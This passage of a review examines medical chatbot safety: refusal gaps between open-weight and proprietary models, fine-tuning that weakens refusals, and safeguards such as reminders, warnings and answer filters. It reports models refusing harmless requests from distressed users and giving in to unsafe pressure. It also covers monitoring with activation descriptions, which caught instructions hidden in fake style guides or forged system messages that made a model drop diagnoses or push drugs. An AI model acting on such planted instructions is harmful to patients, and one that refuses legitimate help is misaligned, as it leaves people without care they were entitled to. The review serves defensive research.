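Differences in safety training are the most plausible main cause, but also the hardest to measure, because developers rarely publish enough about their methods. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect. In tests by Kuznetsov and colleagues, the open-weight Command-R7B answered 0.96% of harmful requests with no added text, compared with 7.12% for Llama-3.1-8B. A difference of one billion parameters can hardly explain a sevenfold gap, which probably comes from how Cohere and Meta trained these models.

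The success of gpt-oss-20B supports the same conclusion. OpenAI released its weights but presumably trained it with methods similar to those it used for its proprietary models. If so, a developer can carry good safety training over to an open-weight model.

Larger models do seem to be better at recognizing false claims. In the benchmark by Omar and colleagues, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. A larger model usually has more medical knowledge, so it is more likely to notice an error.

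Knowledge helps less when the task is to write disinformation, and the very large DeepSeek models complied almost every time. In the study by Kanaan and colleagues, Gemma-2-27B acted on more false notices than Gemma-2-9B when the models had not rated the notices first (97% against 91%), but on fewer when they had (72% against 83%). Size may therefore help a model judge a claim without reliably affecting how it then acts.

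### Filters and system prompts around the model

ChatGPT combines a language model with a system prompt, and it may also run separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* notes that commercial services from OpenAI and Microsoft normally block plainly harmful requests. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets none of this unless they add it themselves.

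OpenAI's models have given very different results in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which suggests that the product can matter. Yang and colleagues found that GPT models refused more disinformation through Copilot than through ChatGPT, and attributed this to extra safeguards in Copilot. Within nine months, Modi and colleagues found the opposite, with 67% compliance for Copilot and 0% for ChatGPT. The two products ran slightly different models in the second study (GPT-5 and GPT-5.1), so the difference cannot be attributed to the product alone. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that Copilot may have searched the web without being asked.

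In the study by Kanaan and colleagues, adding a credibility rating to the conversation reduced harmful actions by an average of 15 points without any change to the models. The rating made no difference to Qwen3-14B, so a safeguard that works for one model may fail for another.

Instructions can also make a product worse. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) evaluated 1,500 medical chatbots that people had built on ChatGPT. Between 25% and 30% of them had low factual accuracy. As a group, they were more accurate than ten open-weight models, but their results were less stable. All these chatbots run on OpenAI's models, so much of the variation among them presumably comes from what their creators added.

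### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, including on examples of harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Chen and colleagues cheaply trained Llama 3 8B to refuse more, and the same method could presumably train it to refuse less at a similar cost.

Training may also weaken refusals by accident. If a hospital trains a model on thousands of clinical questions whose answers are all cooperative, the model may become less likely to refuse. This could partly explain the weak results of medical models, though the benchmark by Omar and colleagues did not test refusals.

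Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken a model's safeguards. The warmth training by Ibrahim and colleagues hardly affected refusals of harmful requests. Proprietary models can also be fine-tuned, and GPT-4o was one of the models in that study. OpenAI lets customers train some of its models through its own service, where it can check the training examples or withdraw access. A developer has no such control over weights that somebody has already downloaded.

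### Comparing a small model with a commercial product

An invented example shows what happens when all these causes vary together. Suppose that researchers send 100 harmful requests to an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters running on a laptop, and to the latest commercial chatbot. The first answers 40 and the second answers 5. They might have reached the same two figures through these steps:

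| System | Harmful answers per 100 |
|---|---|
| Small model, older safety training, no filter | 40 |
| Large model, older safety training, no filter | 30 |
| Large model, newer safety training, no filter | 15 |
| Large model, newer safety training, filter that stops two thirds of harmful answers | 5 |

The 35-point gap comes entirely from size, training and the filter, not from the weights being public. The open-weight developer could change all three while keeping the weights public.

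The example also shows why researchers can't assign a fixed number of points to each cause. The filter removes 10 harmful answers in the last step, but it would remove about 27 if it were applied to the small model. The filter's apparent importance depends on how many harmful answers the model would give without it.

Studies comparing the two kinds of model mix these causes in different ways. Kuznetsov and colleagues ran their five open-weight models on a single graphics card, which limited the models' size, and accessed the proprietary ones through APIs. Using APIs excluded most of what a consumer chatbot adds to its model, but differences in size and training remained. The audit by Modi and colleagues tested complete products, so it is a good guide to what the public gets, though not to the underlying models.

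### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of open-weight and proprietary models would start with models of similar size and release date. Developers often keep the size of proprietary models secret, in which case researchers could match models by their scores on ordinary medical exams. Pairs from the same developer, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT or Google's Gemma and Gemini, would be especially useful because they are more likely to share training methods.

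The researchers would then need to separate the effects of the model from those of the product built around it. They could run each open-weight model with and without a system prompt and filters like those of a commercial chatbot, and test each proprietary model through both its programming interface and the consumer product. If the gap between open-weight and proprietary models shrank when both had filters, the filters would explain part of it. The programming interface may also do some filtering, so the proprietary models might never be tested entirely without filters.

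Each request should be worded in several ways, both direct and disguised, because whether Gemini and DeepSeek did better or worse than their competitors depended on the wording. To measure the effect of emotional framing, each wording would need frightened, pleading and neutral versions of about the same length. The requests should be medical, and chosen so that models refuse some but not all of the neutral versions.

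Proprietary models are also harder to study because, as *Why LLMs Give In* points out, they can change without notice. The study used five open-weight models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, partly to keep the models and their settings fixed over 1.2 million trials. A comparison with proprietary models should therefore finish within a few days, record the exact versions, and repeat some neutral requests at the end to check for changes.

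The number of models matters more than the number of prompts. Judging by how much the effect of stress varied between models in the experiment by Kuznetsov and colleagues, a study would need roughly 27 models in each group, rather than their five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed. A study of that size is feasible, since the robotic attendant benchmark included 26 proprietary models and 46 open-weight ones.

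## Safeguards and their cost to distressed users

Short warnings, extra training and checks on a model's answers can reduce false or harmful output. But only one of the main experiments on these safeguards applied anything like emotional pressure, and that pressure came from a hospital superior, not a patient. Some safeguards also make models less willing to help with legitimate requests, which could harm patients who write in distress.

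### Warning the model about invented details

The easiest safeguard to add is an extra sentence in the prompt. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested one on six models with 300 short cases designed by physicians (figures from Medical Economics, 2025). Each case contained one invented medical detail, such as a fake disease, symptom or test. The models reviewed the cases without guidance and then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. A response failed if it elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining how to treat the fake disease.

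Omar and colleagues found that the caution lowered the average failure rate from 66% to 44% (odds ratio 0.40). GPT-4o did best, with its failure rate falling from 53% to 23%. Eyal Klang says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* that the caution cut errors "nearly in half", which overstates the one-third drop in the average rate. Changing the models' temperature, which controls how random their word choice is, made no significant difference.

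*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) later tested GPT-5. Without a caution, the model adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, a higher rate than GPT-4o's, but adding a caution reduced this to 7.67%. GPT-5 may follow instructions more closely, including an instruction to be suspicious.

Every case in the first study contained an invented term, so a model that doubted anything unfamiliar would have scored perfectly. Rare diseases also have unfamiliar names, and the study cannot show whether the caution would make a model dismiss a patient who has one. The study also compared prompts with and without the caution, but did not compare calm and frightened versions of the same case.

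### A safety reminder under threat and urgency

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* is the experiment that came closest to testing a safeguard under emotional pressure. Models played hospital staff who received unsafe requests, and some prompts included a safety reminder between the pressure and the answer options. One version of the reminder stressed hospital policy, another the patient's immediate risk, and a third the need to verify details such as identity and consent.

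The reminder lowered the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that it helped 19 of the 20 models. The table gives rates for four of the conditions, calculated from the counts in Omar's supplement.

| Pressure on the model | Harmful choices, no reminder | Harmful choices, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
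| None | 16.1% | 9.2% |
| Urgency | 16.4% | 10.1% |
| Threat of a bad evaluation or report | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| Order from a senior clinician | 17.6% | 10.6% |

The reminder still worked under threat and urgency, though slightly less well than without pressure. The difference was larger in the 100 cases based on real discharge notes, where the reminder reduced harmful choices from 48.6% to 22.0% without pressure, but only from 46.7% to 25.3% under threat. A threat may therefore weaken a safeguard even when it doesn't increase harmful choices by itself.

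The reminder also nearly gave away the answer, because one of the two safe options in each case was usually to escalate the problem to someone else, and two of the three reminders told the model to escalate in certain circumstances. Without pressure, the reminder raised the share of responses choosing to escalate from 27.9% to 41.6%. Every case contained an unsafe request, so the experiment cannot show how often a reminded model would escalate a reasonable one.

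A junior doctor can refuse a bullying superior's improper order and report it, but a frightened patient who begs for a scan still needs an explanation, reassurance and advice about when to return.

### Warnings that block legitimate actions

To measure the drawbacks of a warning, Kanaan and colleagues paired each of their 196 false notices with a genuine one from the same fictional organization, then tested whether models acted on both. Most of the false notices had nothing to do with medicine.

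Models still carried out the harmful action 27% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, after rating a false notice untrustworthy. The researchers then tried a short advance warning about misleading information. All the rates in the table come from tests in which the model first rated the notice's credibility.

| Model | Harmful action, without then with warning | Legitimate action, without then with warning |
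|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75%, then 53% | 96%, then 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83%, then 79% | 99%, then 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99%, then 97% | 100%, then 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72%, then 52% | 99%, then 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29%, then 7% | 89%, then 48% |

Compared with unrelated text of the same length, the warning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3-14B. But it also made the safest model, Gemini-3.6-Flash, much less useful. It stopped that model from carrying out 22 of every 100 harmful actions, but also 41 of every 100 legitimate ones. Most messages in ordinary use are presumably genuine, so the loss of usefulness could outweigh the gain in safety.

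The study did not compare emotional and neutral versions of the same notice. Its closest test added recognizable signs of a scam, which lowered the models' credibility ratings by about one point out of seven but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. Wording that makes a model more suspicious may therefore do little to change how it acts.

### Inoculating models against misinformation

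Psychologists use inoculation to make people harder to mislead. They warn people that someone may try to deceive them, show them a weakened example of the deception and explain what is wrong with it, hoping they will then recognise real attempts. In a 2026 commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko argued that language models need a similar immunisation against misinformation. Kanaan and colleagues classify this proposal as a defence applied during training.

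The first version tested needed no training and put a warning, misleading examples and refutations in the prompt. It did not outperform the simple forewarning in any of the five models, even when the examples had the same format as the false notices.

Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the correct action. They trained a control version of each model only on genuine notices. They tested the models on 204 real attacks from fact-checking archives and scam text messages, none of which had appeared in training.

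| Model and test | Harmful action, untrained | Trained on genuine notices only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rates credibility first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rates credibility first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% |

Training on both kinds of notice greatly reduced harmful actions when the model rated credibility first. Without that step the benefit was smaller, and for Llama-3.1-8B it varied so much between three training runs that it may not be real. With the rating step, the trained Llama-3.1-8B still completed 96.6% of legitimate requests, but the trained Gemma-2-9B completed only 83.9%, compared with 99.3% for its control version.

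Training the control models on only genuine, cooperative examples made both more likely to carry out harmful actions. Although these examples were not clinical, the result supports the suspicion that ordinary clinical fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's resistance, which is a concern for hospitals that want to fine-tune their own model.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models to reject illogical drug requests, which is closer to medicine but did not involve emotional wording either. Inoculating a model against emotional prompts would probably require training examples from frightened users with false beliefs and from frightened users with sound requests. If fear appeared only alongside refusals, the model could learn to refuse frightened people.

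### Checking answers against medical knowledge

A filter can also check an answer after the model has written it. One design compares the answer with a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and their relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The filter then flags harmful content.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a test of such a filter by Alber and colleagues, who had added medical misinformation to models' training data. The filter caught 91.9% of harmful answers. The review reports a precision of 81.3% (the share of flagged answers that were harmful), though its combined score implies 80.3%. Either way, about one flagged answer in five was a false alarm. That share would rise in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test.

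A filter of this kind is attractive for emotional prompts because, if it reads only the answer, a plea in the user's message cannot influence it directly. The test did not cover this, and a filter for false claims would also miss an unjustified scan ordered with an accurate explanation.

Another approach is to retrieve medical guidelines and give them to the model before it answers. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, retrieval reduced the rate of invented content from 42% to 4%, as scored by an automated judge. The share of answers with a real, traceable citation rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%. This second result is more dependable because it didn't rely on the judge.

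Retrieval helps a model that lacks the right information, but it may help less when the model has that information and gives in anyway. In the emergency care simulation by Peng and colleagues, every model had the relevant guideline in its instructions, yet acquiescence rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

### Monitoring the model's internal state

Some bad answers look entirely normal. If a hidden instruction makes a model leave a tumour out of a summary, a filter that sees only the summary has nothing to flag. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, therefore tried monitoring the model's internal activations, mainly in the open-weight Gemma-3-27B:

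1. The model reads a medical record or image and writes an answer.
2. A second model, the verbalizer, translates the activations at each word fragment of the answer into a short description in plain language.
3. A third model reads these descriptions and looks for signs of manipulation. Separately, it does the same with the answer.

The third model never receives the original input, so an instruction hidden in that input cannot take control of it. The descriptions, which the researchers call "thoughts", are another model's interpretation of numbers and may partly reflect that model's training.

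The team tested two attacks, one that made the model leave out diagnoses and one that made it recommend particular drugs. They hid the instructions in a fake style guide or a forged system message. The table shows how many of 50 manipulated text records the monitor flagged.

| Attack and hiding place | Flagged from internal descriptions | Flagged from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omit diagnoses, style guide | 49 | 2 |
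| Omit diagnoses, forged message | 45 | 1 |
| Recommend drugs, style guide | 39 | 12 |
| Recommend drugs, forged message | 7 | 0 |

The internal descriptions revealed far more than the answers did. Two physicians also flagged almost none of the answers with missing diagnoses, so having people review the answers would probably not have helped. The monitor raised at most two false alarms in 50 unmanipulated text records.

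The gap in the last row is serious because that attack made the model recommend the target drug every time. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor flagged the same attack in 6 of 50 cases, as often as it flagged unmanipulated records. The method also takes a lot of computation because it requires a translation for every fragment of the answer.

Hauke and colleagues did not test emotional prompts, and their monitor might wrongly flag appropriate answers to them. Its instructions list unwarranted reassurance as a sign of an attack, because the attack that omitted diagnoses also imposed a cheerful tone. An appropriate answer to a frightened patient may also be reassuring. The monitor's low false-alarm rate was measured on summaries and drug recommendations, so it may not hold for such conversations.

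In a second experiment, more relevant to jailbreaks, the researchers sent the model 20 unsafe medical requests. It refused 14 and fulfilled six. While the model was still reading, the descriptions showed a safety concern for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and also for those it later fulfilled, but for none of 20 harmless ones.

Recognizing a request as harmful and refusing it thus seem to be separate steps. If emotional appeals mainly affect refusal, which nobody has shown, a monitor that checks whether the model has recognized harm could still catch the request. Hauke and colleagues also warn that a monitor using this signal alone would flag too many harmless but sensitive medical questions. A worried parent asking how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child could easily be flagged in the same way as someone planning harm.

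### Why distress is a poor sign of an attack

A safeguard that treats emotional wording as suspicious would also flag genuine patients, because people with health problems are often upset. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 health messages, ten of them attacks. Five of the attacks use emotional appeals, and so do 1,000 genuine patients. A filter that blocked every emotional message would stop five attacks, miss the other five, and turn away 1,000 patients.

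The numbers are invented, but the filter would do badly under any realistic assumptions, because attackers are rare and distress is common. It would also target a fairly weak kind of attack, judging by how poorly crisis narratives worked in the audit by Hussain and colleagues. An attacker whose plea failed could rewrite it calmly, which a panicked patient is less likely to think of doing.

A better approach is to judge the requested content, so the model doesn't have to guess why the user is upset. OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. According to its GPT-5 documentation, models were traditionally trained to either help fully or refuse outright, which can be brittle when a prompt obscures the user's purpose. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which are meant to help as much as is safe. A frightened user who asks for an unproven cancer cure could then get an explanation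 of why it doesn't work and what to ask an oncologist, and so could a user who wants a leaflet promoting the cure, whatever their motive.

### Refusing people who need help

Models may already refuse distressed users too often, even without an emotion filter. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, both models refused harmless requests more often when the user expressed emotion, although there were hardly any harmful answers to prevent. The requests covered more than medicine, and both models were small, so the results may not apply to a current health chatbot. They still show that extra caution towards emotional users can lead to more refusals of harmless requests with no visible benefit.

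Even a polite and accurate answer can fail a distressed user if it leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. The researchers also had serious concerns about its safeguards for people in a suicidal crisis.

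OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares how the August and October 2025 versions of the model handle emotional conversations, on a scale where 1 is best. The score for avoiding disallowed responses rose from 0.273 to 0.926 in mental-health conversations and from 0.507 to 0.976 in conversations about emotional reliance. These are large improvements by OpenAI's own measure, but a model could also raise such a score by becoming evasive, which would avoid disallowed responses without giving users useful ones.

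It is also unclear how much accuracy a developer must give up to make a model kind. Warmth training by Ibrahim and colleagues made models less accurate, especially with sad users, which suggests that the two goals can conflict. Yet in the emergency care simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to show empathy and never granted an unjustified request. At least one model can therefore stay firm when told to show empathy, although the acquiescence rate does not measure how kind its refusals were.

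Tests of safeguards would be more informative if they included both calm and frightened patients, with some in each group making justified requests and others making unjustified ones, and scored each answer separately for accuracy and empathy. A good safeguard would make the model agree to fewer unjustified requests without making it less helpful to frightened patients whose requests are justified.

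### Why users may not catch the error

Developers cannot rely on users to notice a false answer, especially a friendly one. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a prepared list and received a false answer, and some answers were more conversational than others. One claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

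Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who ran the study, think a conversational style reduces people's usual suspicion that a machine lacks human judgment. This makes the results on warmth training more worrying, because a friendly style could introduce errors and make users less likely to question them.

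The experiment also compared four designs for checking the answer: no option to verify it, a small warning icon, an optional button and a button that users had to click before continuing. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. Nearly half of participants clicked the button when it was optional. Some of them may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the difference between those who clicked and those who didn't probably overstates the button's effect.

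These results suggest that a standard disclaimer offers little protection. AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports that such disclaimers became significantly less common in models' medical answers between 2022 and 2025. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the largest user study of how the public uses chatbots for medical decisions, which found that inaccurate and inconsistent information put users at risk.

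The Penn State participants asked prepared questions and had no particular reason to be afraid. A frightened patient might check an answer more carefully because more is at stake, or might accept it because it is what they hoped to hear. A mandatory check could help in the second case, but in an emergency it would also delay the advice to call an ambulance.
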